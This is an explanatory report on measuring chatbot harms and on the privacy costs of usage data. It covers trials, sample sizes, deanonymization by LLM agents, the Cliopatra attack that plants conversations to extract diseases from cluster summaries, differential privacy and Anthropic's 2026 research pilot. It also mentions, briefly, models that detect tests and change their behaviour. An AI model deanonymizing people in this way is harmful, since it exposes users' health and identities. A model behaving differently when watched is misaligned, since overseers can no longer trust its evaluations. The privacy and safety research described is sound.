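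Participants had also agreed to a study in which they might see persuasive material, which could have made them more wary. The hidden-persuasion group did notice something, since they were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

In another trial, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for advice each day for five days. The trial compared an ordinary model with one that drew on earlier conversations and one that drew on a questionnaire. People who used the personalised models differed from those who used the ordinary one in their attitudes and behaviour when seeking advice and sharing information. A five-day trial may show people starting to share more, but not whether they stop asking their friends for advice.

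### Staggered releases

When a developer can't run a trial, it can learn something by releasing a feature to some users earlier than others. Suppose a chatbot gains a long-term memory in Canada in March and in Australia in May. Between February and April, the share of sessions with signs of emotional dependence rises from 0.20 to 0.26 percent in Canada and from 0.18 to 0.21 percent in Australia. The Australian rise must have other causes, since nobody there has the feature yet. If the same causes added as much in Canada, the feature accounts for the rest:

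(0.26 − 0.20) − (0.21 − 0.18) = 0.03 percentage points

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if the two countries would have changed by the same amount without the feature. The developer can test this assumption by checking whether the two countries' rates moved together in the months before March, and whether Australia has its own extra rise after May. Neither check would catch an event that affected only Canada in March, such as a popular television programme about chatbot romances.

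The order of release matters too. If the developer divides users into 50 regions and randomly chooses which get the feature first, it has a randomized trial until the last region gets it. If it instead starts with paying customers who asked for the feature, the early and late groups may already have been changing at different rates before the release.

### Comparing before and after a release

The weakest of these designs compares everyone before a change with everyone after it. METR used it to study how much time coding agents save. Anthropic sampled about 250,000 Claude Code conversations for METR in April and May 2026, from consumer users who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. Anthropic chose the dates so that the sample would span the release of a new Claude model.

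METR had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, then compared the estimate with the time the task took with different Claude models. According to Anthropic, METR found in preliminary results that newer models save users significantly more time than older ones.

The new model is a plausible cause, but not the only one. People who try a model in its first week may be more skilled than those who wait, and they may also save up hard tasks for it. If Claude overestimates how long people would need for hard tasks, the new model would appear to save more time even if it worked no faster. METR found that Claude's estimates were correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers, but estimates can be perfectly correlated with the truth and still be twice as high. That kind of error would cancel out when METR compared two models on similar tasks, but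 not if the size of the error depended on the task.

METR also couldn't check whether the same people became faster, because the sample didn't follow users from one model to the next. Anthropic draws a new random sample for each outside study, and says it would have to reconsider its privacy analysis if it supported research that follows people over time.

More measurements make a before-and-after comparison more convincing. With only one monthly measurement on each side of a release, a researcher can't distinguish a jump from a trend already under way. Twenty weekly measurements on each side make a sudden change in the week of the release easy to see, although something else that happened that week, such as a price cut or publicity, could still have caused it.

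### How many sessions a trial needs

Rare harms require very large trials. Suppose a developer believes that a new version of its chatbot will reduce a harm from 0.20 to 0.15 percent of sessions. It randomly gives each version to one group, or arm, of the trial. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, each arm needs roughly this many sessions:

sessions per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

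The number 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, which means that if the versions were equally harmful, the developer would have a 5 percent chance of wrongly declaring a difference in either direction. The number 0.84 gives the trial 80 percent power, an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. With these rates, the calculation is:

7.84 × (0.001996 + 0.001498) ÷ 0.0005² ≈ 110,000

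In 110,000 sessions, the developer would expect about 220 cases with the old version and 165 with the new one. Chance alone would typically change that difference of 55 by about 20, so a much smaller trial would often miss the improvement.

The formula treats every session as independent, which would be roughly true if the developer chose a version at random for each session. But then most users would get both versions, and a harm that builds up over weeks could not be traced to either. The developer should usually assign each user to one version instead. Sessions from the same user tend to resemble each other, as sessions in the same code repository do, so the trial then needs more of them. If each user has m sessions, the developer multiplies the total by:

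1 + (m − 1) × within-user correlation

The correlation is 0 if a user's sessions are no more alike than sessions from different users, and 1 if they are all the same. With 20 sessions per user and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so each arm needs about 214,000 sessions, or 10,700 users. Running the trial longer, so that each user has 200 sessions, would still require about 6,000 users per arm.

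A correlation of 0.05 may be too low for emotional harms, because Phang and colleagues found that a few heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues. If the correlation were 0.3, each arm would need about 730,000 sessions.

Classifier errors further increase the number of sessions needed. With 90 percent recall and 99.9 percent specificity, the flagged rates would be about 0.28 and 0.23 percent, and each arm would need around 200,000 sessions before the adjustment for repeated users. The developer also has to check that the classifier works equally well on both versions.

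The ChatGPT trial produced 31,857 conversations, or about 3,500 in each of its nine groups. At these rates, a group would contain about seven cases of the harm with the old version and five with the new one. A trial of that size can detect changes in loneliness, because every participant has a loneliness score, but detecting a change in a harm this rare would require at least thirty times as many conversations per group.

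## Judging the privacy cost of each form

The studies that answer the hardest questions need the most personal records, such as weeks of chats linked to answers about mood. Anyone who requests such data, or publishes results from them, should first work out what an outsider could learn about one person.

### A test for any release

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, includes a test that works for any kind of data in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The test consists of three questions: Could someone single out one person's record because no other record has the same combination of details? Could they match it to information about the same person held elsewhere? Could they infer something specific about an identifiable person? The guidelines appeared as a draft in July, and the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) gives 30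 October 2026 as the deadline for comments.

If the answer to every question is no, the EDPB treats the data as anonymous. If any answer is yes, the data needs a closer look, because a record can be unique and still impossible to connect with anyone. The protection has to work for every person in the dataset, so if an intruder can reliably identify one person in 10,000, the dataset as a whole isn't anonymous.

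An inference counts only if it depends on the person's own data. Suppose a study finds that most people who stop a certain antidepressant sleep badly. A reader can guess that this applies to a woman who stopped taking it, whether or not she was in the study. The EDPB suggests removing the person's record, producing the results again, and seeing whether the conclusion still follows.

The answers also depend on who is trying to identify someone. The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses a standard called the motivated intruder. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* describes the intruder as a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone, uses public sources and AI tools, and may question people who know the target. This could be a journalist, a stalker or an estranged partner. The intruder has to be fairly certain of the identification,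 so a lucky guess doesn't count as a disclosure.

The table applies the test to each form as an outsider might receive it, without account names.

| Form | Single out a person? | Match to other records? | Infer something specific? | What lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw transcripts | Usually | Yes, if the person has described the same things elsewhere | Yes, anything the user disclosed | Consent; reading only in a secure environment |
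| Classifier-flag counts | Only in small groups | Rarely | Yes, by subtracting one total from another | Large groups; random noise |
| Cluster summaries | Rarely, unless a summary repeats one user's details | Sometimes, to a tool or organisation | Disputed | A high minimum number of users; human review |
| Agent telemetry | Often, from exact times and sequences | Yes, to public code or a customer's records | Working hours, employer, projects | Durations instead of clock times |
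| Survey-linked panels | Almost always | Yes, if they include dates, demographics or text | Changes in health or mood | Consent; secure environment; fewer details |
| User reports | Usually; some reporters give their names | Yes | Yes, including about relatives and colleagues | Editing before publication |

### Why removing names is not enough

A transcript can identify a user who never gives her name. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she stopped a medicine without telling her doctor. She also mentions that she teaches the cello, moved to a small town in Maine last spring and is training for a marathon. Few people fit all three of those descriptions, so someone who finds her teaching page and her race results can put a name to the transcript and learn about the medicine.

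In 2006, Netflix published the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers without their names, and researchers identified some of them by matching the ratings with those on the film site IMDb. Doing the same with free text used to take a skilled investigator hours, but it now takes little effort with a language model that can search the web.

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, with identifying details removed. Within weeks, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) linked 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues believe they identified 9 of 33 scientists, though they had no list of true names to check against. Both studies chose scientists who had talked about their research, which anyone can look up. *AgentDoxx* (Wen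 and Li, 2026) searched all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches that passed its checks, or 3.4 percent. This rate is a better guide to the whole collection, although a more thorough search might find more matches.

To get a test with known answers, Wen and Li had a model write 822 interviews based on real people who had linked to public pages about themselves. The five strongest AI set-ups named the right person in 47 to 48 percent of them. The researchers then masked names and similar details in a sample of transcripts that models could identify, and at least one model still identified the person in 85.3 percent of the sample. That rate can't be applied to ordinary chats, because the sample included only transcripts that were already identifiable and that described people with public web pages.

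The models' confidence was also a fairly good guide to whether they were right. For six of the set-ups, 89 to 97 percent of high-confidence answers were correct, so an intruder would know which names to trust.

Lermen and colleagues paid only $1 to $4 per profile in a larger test on users of the forum Hacker News. Their system correctly identified 226 of 338 people, and 90 percent of the names it gave were right. All 338 had openly linked their forum accounts to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed those links for the test, but these people were probably still easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous.

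All these tests relied on public information or on what the models already knew, so they provide little evidence about the risk from an intruder who knows the target personally. The woman's husband could recognise her from the bad sleep and the date she stopped taking the pills, without searching for anything.

Replacing true details with plausible false ones protects people better than masking. In Wen and Li's tests, this replacement halved the models' average accuracy. But a researcher studying medication advice needs to know which medicine the user actually stopped taking, so some of the most identifying details have to stay.

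### How small counts leak

Published totals contain no wording and no account identifiers, so they are the safest of the six forms when the groups are large. When the groups are small, a reader can sometimes subtract one total from another to find one person's figure. In the EDPB's example, a company reports paying its engineers €550,000 a year. Its internal figures show that it has six engineers and that a team of five of them earns €480,000 in total. Anyone who has both sets of figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

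Classifier counts can leak private information in the same way. Suppose a university department reports that a classifier flagged 3 of its 41 chatbot users for possible distress, and a second table shows 2 among the 40 permanent staff. Anyone in the department who compares the tables can tell that the classifier flagged the one temporary lecturer.

Leaving small numbers out of a table doesn't always hide them. In Anthropic's example, 70 percent of a cluster of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 percent show medium. Readers can work out that the remaining conversation showed high frustration, even if the table omits that category. Anthropic accepts such leaks unless they reveal something about an identifiable person, a small group or an organisation. That rule is reasonable for a sample of strangers from around the world, but it is a poor one for a single workplace.

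### Records that follow a person or an agent

Following people over time makes their records longer, and longer records are more often unique. Suppose a panel has 10,000 members who rate their mood from 1 to 10 every week. If the answers were spread evenly and varied independently, about 1,000 people would share each answer in the first week. After four weeks there would be 10,000 possible sequences, and each member would share theirs with one other person on average. After six weeks, 99 percent of members would have a unique sequence. Real moods vary less from week to week, so this would take longer, but a real panel also records ages, dates and hours of use, which help tell members apart.

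Details that also appear elsewhere, such as the week someone lost a job or had a baby, can identify the person behind a record. A series of mood scores identifies nobody by itself, even if it is unique, because no one else has a copy to compare it with. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier work in which four points of time and place singled out 95 percent of people in mobile-phone data.

Agent telemetry has similar risks even when it omits all text. The EDPB describes phone-location records without names, in which one user spends every weeknight in one residential building and every working day in one office. Those two addresses would often be enough to identify the user. An agent's log could also identify an engineer. If the agent publishes code to a public repository at 14:03:27, anyone with the log can match that time to an entry and see the rest of the engineer's working day. A study of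 how long engineers take to approve commands needs only durations, so the researcher can drop the clock times. Logs that include the details of each command need more care, because they may contain names of customers who have never used the agent.

A user who reports a harm has chosen to disclose it, though perhaps only to a regulator. The parent whose complaint to the FTC described their son's funeral might be recognisable to friends, even with the name removed. Clicking a feedback button can also disclose more than users expect. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the policies of five chatbot services as of February 2026. At at least two of them, a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down overrode the user's refusal to let the company train on that conversation.

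### The dispute over cluster summaries

Anthropic designed cluster summaries to avoid these risks, with layers of protection that include minimum group sizes and an automated privacy check. The dispute is over whether these layers are enough when none has a mathematical guarantee.

In *Cliopatra* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz tested their own copy of the system in March 2026. They mixed invented medical conversations with real ones from WildChat and simulated an attacker who could add conversations to the sample. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the disease from the published summaries. With Claude models running the system, the attacker correctly identified the disease for 39 of 100 targets, compared with 22 for a model that guessed from the same three facts. With another company's models, the attacker identified it for 81.

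The attack became less effective in larger samples. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the attack succeeded 63 percent of the time in samples of 1,000 conversations, 54 percent in samples of 10,000, and 52 percent in samples of 100,000, compared with 50 percent for guessing alone. In the largest samples, the summaries still exposed two people. The attacker could tell which answers came from a leak, and those answers were always right, so even these few leaks were disclosures by the ICO's standard.

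Across four families of models, the automated privacy check examined 205 summaries that had revealed a disease and found no violations. It gave the highest possible privacy score to more than half of them, on the grounds that they contained no names and only common symptoms.

Annamalai and colleagues did not attack Anthropic's real system. Their targets each stated an age, symptoms and a disease in one conversation, and that conversation was always in the sample. In a real study, a target's conversation might have a one in 400 chance of being selected, and the attacker's conversations would have to be selected in the same draw. Anthropic's studies with outside groups also used larger samples than any in this test.

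*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested whether summaries repeat identifying text word for word. Mehta planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations. When the summaries quoted example conversations, they included planted strings for 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. After Mehta required at least 25 conversations per cluster and removed text that looked like an identifier, no planted strings appeared, and the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

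The result is a good reason never to quote users in a summary, but it is weaker evidence that the safeguards work. The software that removed identifiers had instructions to look for strings like the planted ones, and Mehta didn't test the two safeguards separately. The test also can't detect a paraphrase, so a summary that mentioned "a cello teacher in Maine who stopped her antidepressant" would have passed.

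Anthropic set out its own position in August 2026. It assumes an attacker who knows exactly how the system works, has the most capable AI models, and can use anything a member of the public could reasonably obtain. It counts four outcomes as harms: linking a named person to their use of Claude, learning a sensitive fact about someone, exposing a small group, and revealing an organisation's private plans. It considers planting conversations possible but far too difficult for what an attacker would gain, because the attacker would not know when the sampling would happen or what the researchers would ask. Employees also read every cluster description before release.

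Anthropic gave this document and the clusters from its three outside studies to a privacy team at Imperial College London, which had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to find a violation. The team identified no one, but it linked one cluster, with high confidence, to a popular open-source software project because the description had kept distinctive phrases from the tool. Anthropic doesn't count this as a violation, since many unrelated people use the project. It plans to change how the system words descriptions and to run the team's method on future releases.

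The audit is good evidence about those clusters, but it doesn't refute *Cliopatra*. The Imperial team received finished results, so it could not add conversations before the analysis. Anthropic's threat model also excludes the company's internal use of the system, where staff can turn off the minimum cluster size. The model's list of the attacker's sources doesn't include asking the target's friends or relatives, as the ICO's intruder might.

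In *Research highlight*, a privacy researcher who blogs as Ted criticises Anthropic for presenting the design as inherently private without thoroughly analysing possible attacks. Ted concedes that a mathematical guarantee might be unnecessary in practice, partly because Anthropic wasn't sharing the data publicly. That reason no longer applies to the three outside studies, because Anthropic has since published their clusters.

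### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what a system releases. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A system M is differentially private if, for every possible set of results E:

Pr[M(D) is in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in E] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much including one record can change the likelihood of any result. If epsilon is 0, the results are equally likely with or without the record, so no one can learn anything about the record from them. If epsilon is 1, any result can be at most about 2.7 times as likely with the record as without it. Delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails.

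Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the woman's conversation is in a sample. If epsilon is 1 and delta is negligible, the published results can raise that to 2.7 percent at most. If epsilon is 5, they could raise it to as much as 60 percent. These are worst-case limits, and a real attacker will usually learn much less.

Counts are easy to protect in this way. The system adds a random number to each total, and with an epsilon of 1 it usually changes the total by no more than one or two. A count of 700 is as useful as before. But the university department's totals of 3 and 2 might come out as 4 and 4, so nobody could work out whether the classifier had flagged the lecturer.

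The protection weakens with each release. Knop and Liu (2025) explain in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* that two analyses with the same epsilon have a combined epsilon of twice that value. A weekly count with an epsilon of 1 therefore adds up to 52 over a year for someone who is in the data every week. This is another drawback of following the same people over time.

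### How much detail Google's system loses

Text is much harder to protect than counts. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Google that groups conversations and adds random noise to the centres and sizes of the groups. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list. The system counts the keywords in each group, adds noise to the counts, and keeps the most common ones. A model writes a summary from those keywords alone, so the summary can't include a rare detail that isn't in the keyword list.

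The researchers compared Urania's results with those of a simplified, unprotected version of Anthropic's system. At the loosest privacy setting, Urania covered 72 percent of the topics that the unprotected version found. At the strictest, it covered 8 percent, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. The total epsilon was about 17 at the loosest setting and 5 at the strictest. Many people would consider even an epsilon of 5 weak protection, though that setting lost most of the topics.

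Urania looked better on other measures. When models compared pairs of summaries, they chose Urania's 62 to 70 percent of the time. But when one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, Urania classified the conversation as "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would notice such losses more than models do. For a safety researcher looking for unknown harms, the missing topics matter most, because a new harm is likely to start small.

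Google's researchers tested whether someone could tell from the summaries that a sensitive health conversation was among 100 synthetic ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the unprotected system. The researchers ran only 100 trials with the sensitive conversation and 100 without it. Chance alone would typically move each score by about 0.04, so the test can't really distinguish the two systems, although Knop and Liu consider the result evidence that Urania's protection is significantly stronger.

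*Cliopatra* provides better evidence. Its attack succeeded 63 percent of the time against the copy of Anthropic's system and 47 percent of the time against Urania with an epsilon of 25 and Claude models. Guessing would succeed 50 percent of the time. When Urania's epsilon was 50, the attack succeeded 53 percent of the time with Claude models and 83 percent with another family. Annamalai and colleagues warn that both epsilons are too high to give an adequate guarantee in the worst case, although the lower one worked well against this attack.

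### Protecting a conversation or a user

Urania's guarantee covers one conversation. If the woman discusses her antidepressant in 20 conversations, removing one would change the results very little, but removing all 20 might change them a lot. An epsilon of 1 for each conversation becomes 20 for all 20 together, which allows some results to be 485 million times as likely with her conversations as without them. Knop and Liu describe epsilon as a limit on one user's influence, but the Urania paper lists protection for whole users as an unsolved problem.

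A researcher can avoid this problem by including at most one conversation from each user, which makes the two kinds of protection the same. But the sample can then no longer show how anyone changed over time, and it gives heavy users, who may be at greatest risk, less weight than their share of conversations.

The same distinction applies to minimum cluster sizes. Mehta's rule of 25 conversations could allow a cluster that came entirely from one person. Anthropic's minimum number of accounts is safer.

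### Who reads conversations inside the company

An outsider who receives only summaries may be relying on labels that employees checked by reading real conversations. That reading intrudes on users' privacy even if nothing leaves the company. If people read 30,000 unflagged conversations to find two missed cases, nearly all the users whose conversations they read have nothing to do with the harm.

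Companies already have people read conversations for other purposes. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate possible replies. The contractors don't see usernames, and a model first removes personal information, but OpenAI acknowledges that it misses some. Contractors sometimes also see a summary of what ChatGPT has stored about the user, which can include where the person lives. Some of the users had asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation to itself. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

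All five services that Christakis studied reserve the right to have people read conversations, but only Google's Gemini warned users about this in the chat interface. A research team can reduce the loss of privacy by having a model discard obviously irrelevant conversations first, and by showing readers only the messages they need to judge. Both measures may hide some of the cases the team is looking for.

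### The cost of keeping data longer

Researchers want old conversations so they can relabel them with new classifiers. But hackers could steal anything a company keeps, and courts and governments could demand it.

Christakis found that at one service, agreeing to training extended storage from 30 days to five years, unless the user deleted the conversation. If such a service received a million conversations a day from people who agreed, it would hold about 1.8 billion instead of 30 million, so a single breach could expose about 60 times as many. Among the five services, conversations that people had reviewed could remain stored for up to three years after the user deleted them, and safety scores for up to seven. A score without its conversation is a poor record for research because nobody can check whether it was right, but it could still embarrass the person it describes.

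Publication can't be undone, because nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded. The EDPB expects AI agents to make identification easier, and advises organisations to reassess data they once considered anonymous. A researcher deciding whether to publish transcripts should therefore consider what an intruder could do with the AI models available in five years.

For research inside a company, a random sample can preserve much of the value of the full records. If the service asked users for permission and kept one conversation in a thousand for five years, deleting the rest after 30 days, it would have about 1.8 million old conversations to study instead of 1.8 billion. That is enough to follow common harms from year to year, but a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear only about 18 times in the sample.

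## Getting the data: what developers must agree to, and what can be done without them

Researchers can get some forms of usage data without the developer's help, but others require work from its engineers and lawyers, and sometimes a change to the product. The table lists the possible requests from smallest to largest.

| What the developer must do | What the researcher gets | Staff work | Legal exposure | Commercial reason to refuse |
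|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | User reports, donated transcripts, outside panels, agent logs exported by customers | Answering export requests | Little, because users or customers share their own records | Rivals could train on the transcripts |
| Publish counts | Flag counts and rates | Building and checking classifiers | Plaintiffs could cite the counts to show that the company knew of a harm | Bad headlines that silent rivals avoid |
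| Run a researcher's questions | Cluster summaries, new counts | Refining questions, reviewing every output | Responsibility for any private detail in the results | Less control over what outsiders find |
| Join records to surveys | Survey-linked panels | Obtaining consent, linking records securely | Sensitive data about identifiable people | A link between heavy use and poor wellbeing |
| Change the product at random | Causal evidence | Building and monitoring two versions | Claims from users harmed by the worse version | Proof that a profitable feature does harm |

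Researchers can answer some harder questions without asking more of developers. Velez and colleagues ran their persuasion trial on a chatbot service they had built themselves. An outside team could also pay randomly chosen volunteers to stay off chatbots for a month, then compare them with volunteers who carried on as usual. That would measure the effect of using chatbots at all, which the ChatGPT trial could not do. But only OpenAI can test how its ordinary users respond to a version of ChatGPT that flatters them less.

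Trade secrecy is a much better reason for withholding transcripts than for withholding counts. In *Grounding AI Policy*, written for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US non-profit, Nicholas describes how Berkeley researchers spent about $300 training a competitive chatbot on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. A rival could not train a competitive chatbot on a table of rates or a list of cluster titles.

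Companies have reason to worry about their reputation with every form of data access, and those that publish are at a disadvantage. OpenAI drew press coverage when it published its estimates of suicidal planning among ChatGPT's users. A company that never counts such users avoids that coverage, even if its chatbot handles them worse.

### Donated records and the right to export them

Users can often obtain their own conversations whether or not the developer wants to help researchers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and California's privacy law give people a right to a portable copy of their data. Participants in Karnam and colleagues' study used their right under the European law.

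Europeans' legal right to request their data is easier to use when the product has a download button. In August 2024, Nicholas found that ChatGPT let users download their chats, but Gemini, Claude, Bing's chatbot and Grok did not. Europeans could still make a formal request to any of these companies, but a study that requires volunteers to do this will probably lose some of them.

Some exports contain only what the user supplied. Facebook's export, for example, includes a person's comments but not the posts they commented on. If a chatbot company did the same, its export could include the woman's message about her antidepressant but not the reply in which the chatbot congratulated her. ChatGPT's exports include the replies, so Moore and colleagues could code both sides of each conversation.

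Where no export exists, volunteers can install a browser extension that copies what appears on their screen. This is technically harder, especially for phone apps, and the company may object. In 2021, Facebook shut down a New York University project in which volunteers used an extension to donate copies of the political advertisements they saw. Facebook said its privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission required this. The agency denied it and accused the company of using privacy as a pretext. Nicholas argues that even a weak legal threat can end a project, because researchers may be unable to afford a defence.

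### Terms of service that restrict research

Researchers working with donated transcripts will usually want a model to label them, and the model's provider has rules too. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025.

OpenAI prohibited users from classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits. Anthropic prohibited systems that infer a person's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A team that wanted Claude to label donated chats for loneliness could argue that its study was safety research, but Anthropic might not agree. Anthropic also prohibited some manipulative and deceptive techniques, so trials of hidden persuasion might also be prohibited.

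Companies' terms also commonly forbid getting around a model's safeguards. For example, a donated log might show a user tricking a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions. A researcher who tried the same trick on the current model to see whether the company had fixed the problem could be breaking those terms.

Davidson and colleagues propose a standard addendum that would permit genuine research under ethical oversight. Until companies adopt one, a team can avoid most of these rules by running an open-weight model, which anybody can download, on its own computers. This also avoids sending the donated transcripts to another company. The team still has to read the model's licence.

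### Anthropic's 2026 pilot

Anthropic's pilot with three outside groups is the best example so far of a developer analyzing its own data to answer researchers' questions. The groups were the Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. Anthropic chose them because they had expertise it lacked, and it already knew them and trusted them to cope with the problems of a pilot.

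The partnerships began in February 2026. Each group submitted a proposal and a set of facets, which Anthropic's staff helped reword so that the software could run them. The groups tried the facets on WildChat and could revise them one last time before Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final versions. Anthropic then ran them on about 250,000 conversations per group from April and May, and staff read every cluster description before sharing it. Stanford and Oxford studied Claude.ai, and METR studied Claude Code.

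The groups did not see any conversations. The samples also left out Team and Enterprise customers and API users, so the results don't cover most use by businesses or agents other companies have built on Claude.

The groups then had about 60 days to analyse the results and share a first write-up. By August, only Stanford's full write-up was public. The SALT Lab found that in more than half of conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. In nearly three quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted.

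In Oxford's early results, people were more positive when Claude was warm, and they pushed back when it refused or disagreed. Cheerful users may make Claude warmer, so this doesn't show that warmth improves anyone's mood. Claude also labelled both sides of each conversation, and a friendly exchange could lead it to rate both more highly. METR's results on how much time newer models save are also preliminary.

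Anthropic describes the pilot as slow by its own standards and demanding of staff, and the repeated reviews were a large part of the reason. Anthropic's own researchers using the tool reword a question many times over several weeks, checking the results each time. Outside groups could not do this because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They had to test their questions on WildChat instead, where some flawed questions looked sound.

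### How independent the pilot was

The agreements let the groups publish results that were inconvenient for Anthropic. Anthropic could review their work only for user privacy, accuracy, confidential information, and information that would help people break its rules. It reports that it asked for some corrections to descriptions of its method, and that the findings are the researchers' own. It also published the clusters that the groups received, so other researchers can check whether the conclusions follow from them.

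A right to review accuracy could still cause trouble in a more hostile study. Suppose a group concludes that Claude encourages delusions, and Anthropic replies that the cluster names exaggerate the problem. Cluster names do tend to exaggerate, so the company might well be right, but it would be judging the accuracy of a finding against itself, using conversations the group can't read.

Anthropic chose the three groups, paid for the analysis and will decide who gets access next. A group that wants access again therefore has a reason to soften its criticism, though nothing suggests that these three did. Anthropic also drew the samples, and the groups had no way to check that they were random. An outside auditor could test that by inspecting the sampling code and drawing a second sample.

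Anthropic removed or edited some of the output before sharing it:

| Group | Share of open-ended clusters | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33%, plus one whole facet | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic says it shared most of the clusters that described misuse and withheld only details of how users got around its safeguards. It told the groups which clusters it had changed and why. Separately, Anthropic removed the Oxford facet because of a badly worded question.

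Losing 3 or 4 percent of conversations hardly matters for research on productivity or mood, but it could matter a great deal for a study of misuse. If 1 percent of conversations contained a successful attempt to get around the safeguards, Anthropic could withhold every cluster about them and still share 99 percent of the data. The company has a good reason not to publish methods that work, but it could let an independent reviewer read the withheld clusters and confirm that they contain nothing else.

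None of the three projects set out to count a severe harm. The pilot is therefore good evidence that outsiders can study Claude usage without reading conversations, but much weaker evidence about whether the arrangement would still work if the results could harm the company.

### What has happened to the 2024 proposals

When Nicholas wrote in August 2024, he knew of no AI company that had shared usage data with outside researchers. He proposed three ways for researchers to get such data: data donation, transparency reports and direct access.

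He wanted companies to build the tools for donating chats, ideally an API through which users could send their chats to approved researchers and withdraw permission later. Researchers have mostly had to collect donations in other ways, such as Moore and colleagues' upload process and SWE-chat's logging tool. In 2026, the Center for Humane Technology still described push-button donation as a hypothetical.

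Transparency reports have improved the most. In 2024, the only relevant report Nicholas found was Microsoft's, which he dismissed as mostly marketing language and statistics without context. Since then, OpenAI has published estimates of distress, and Anthropic has published rates of sycophancy and disempowerment. Nicholas also wanted companies to answer questions from outside experts, but OpenAI and Anthropic still choose most of the questions they answer. Under his proposal, if someone fell seriously ill after following a chatbot's advice about a disease, health officials could ask how many people use the chatbot to diagnose that disease.

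Researchers had no direct access to usage data until Anthropic's pilot. Nicholas suggested that companies could run queries for researchers, as Anthropic did. He opposed letting companies veto publication, and Anthropic did not ask for a veto. He also recommended that neutral third parties help approve researchers and projects. The pilot had no such body, and adding one would remove the most obvious doubt about its independence.

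Anthropic believes no outside researchers had previously run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. If so, the other large developers had offered nothing equivalent by August 2026. OpenAI has come closest, through its joint project with the MIT Media Lab and its data clean room, but its staff took part in those studies. Microsoft researchers have published analyses of Copilot logs, and Google researchers have built Urania, which could support a programme like Anthropic's.

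Nicholas asked Meta to label the posts in its research library of public posts that Meta AI had generated, and to let people export their conversations with its chatbots. Neither change would give researchers a random sample of private chats. Nicholas also found that xAI, like OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, had no API for donating chat histories. A researcher interested in Grok or Meta AI should therefore plan to rely on volunteers and public posts.

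### The case for session-level records

The Center for Humane Technology argues that summaries and statistics are not enough for studying how AI affects people's minds and relationships. It wants researchers to have at least transcripts, and preferably to be able to follow the same user across sessions. Researchers would also need to know whether features such as memory were switched on, and to link the transcripts to facts about users, such as their age or loneliness.

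Its main example is Adam Raine, the teenager whose family sued OpenAI. According to court filings, he began using ChatGPT for homework in late 2024 and came to confide in it over the following months. A random sample of single conversations might include one about homework and another about despair, with no sign that the same teenager wrote both. This is a strong argument for following users over time, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to his death.

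The Center also points out that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and can change their behaviour, a problem that records of ordinary use avoid.

It offers medical research as a model. UK Biobank follows half a million volunteers, and approved researchers anywhere in the world can study their health records. In the US Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel System, health data stays with the hospitals and insurers that hold it, and researchers send in a question and receive only the answer. Anthropic's pilot worked in much the same way, but with only one company. The Center wants AI companies to build a shared system so that researchers can put the same question to all of them without needing a contact at each. If all the companies took part, none would be the only one with embarrassing figures.

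For transcripts, a database modeled on UK Biobank is more realistic, because removing identifying details rarely makes months of someone's conversations anonymous. Volunteers would consent to sharing their transcripts, and researchers would read them only in a secure environment. Few people would volunteer during a crisis, but some volunteers would have one after joining.

### Whether EU law will open ChatGPT's records

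European law may soon force OpenAI to share some data. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which places extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. No AI chatbot had been designated before, according to Stanciuc's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026).

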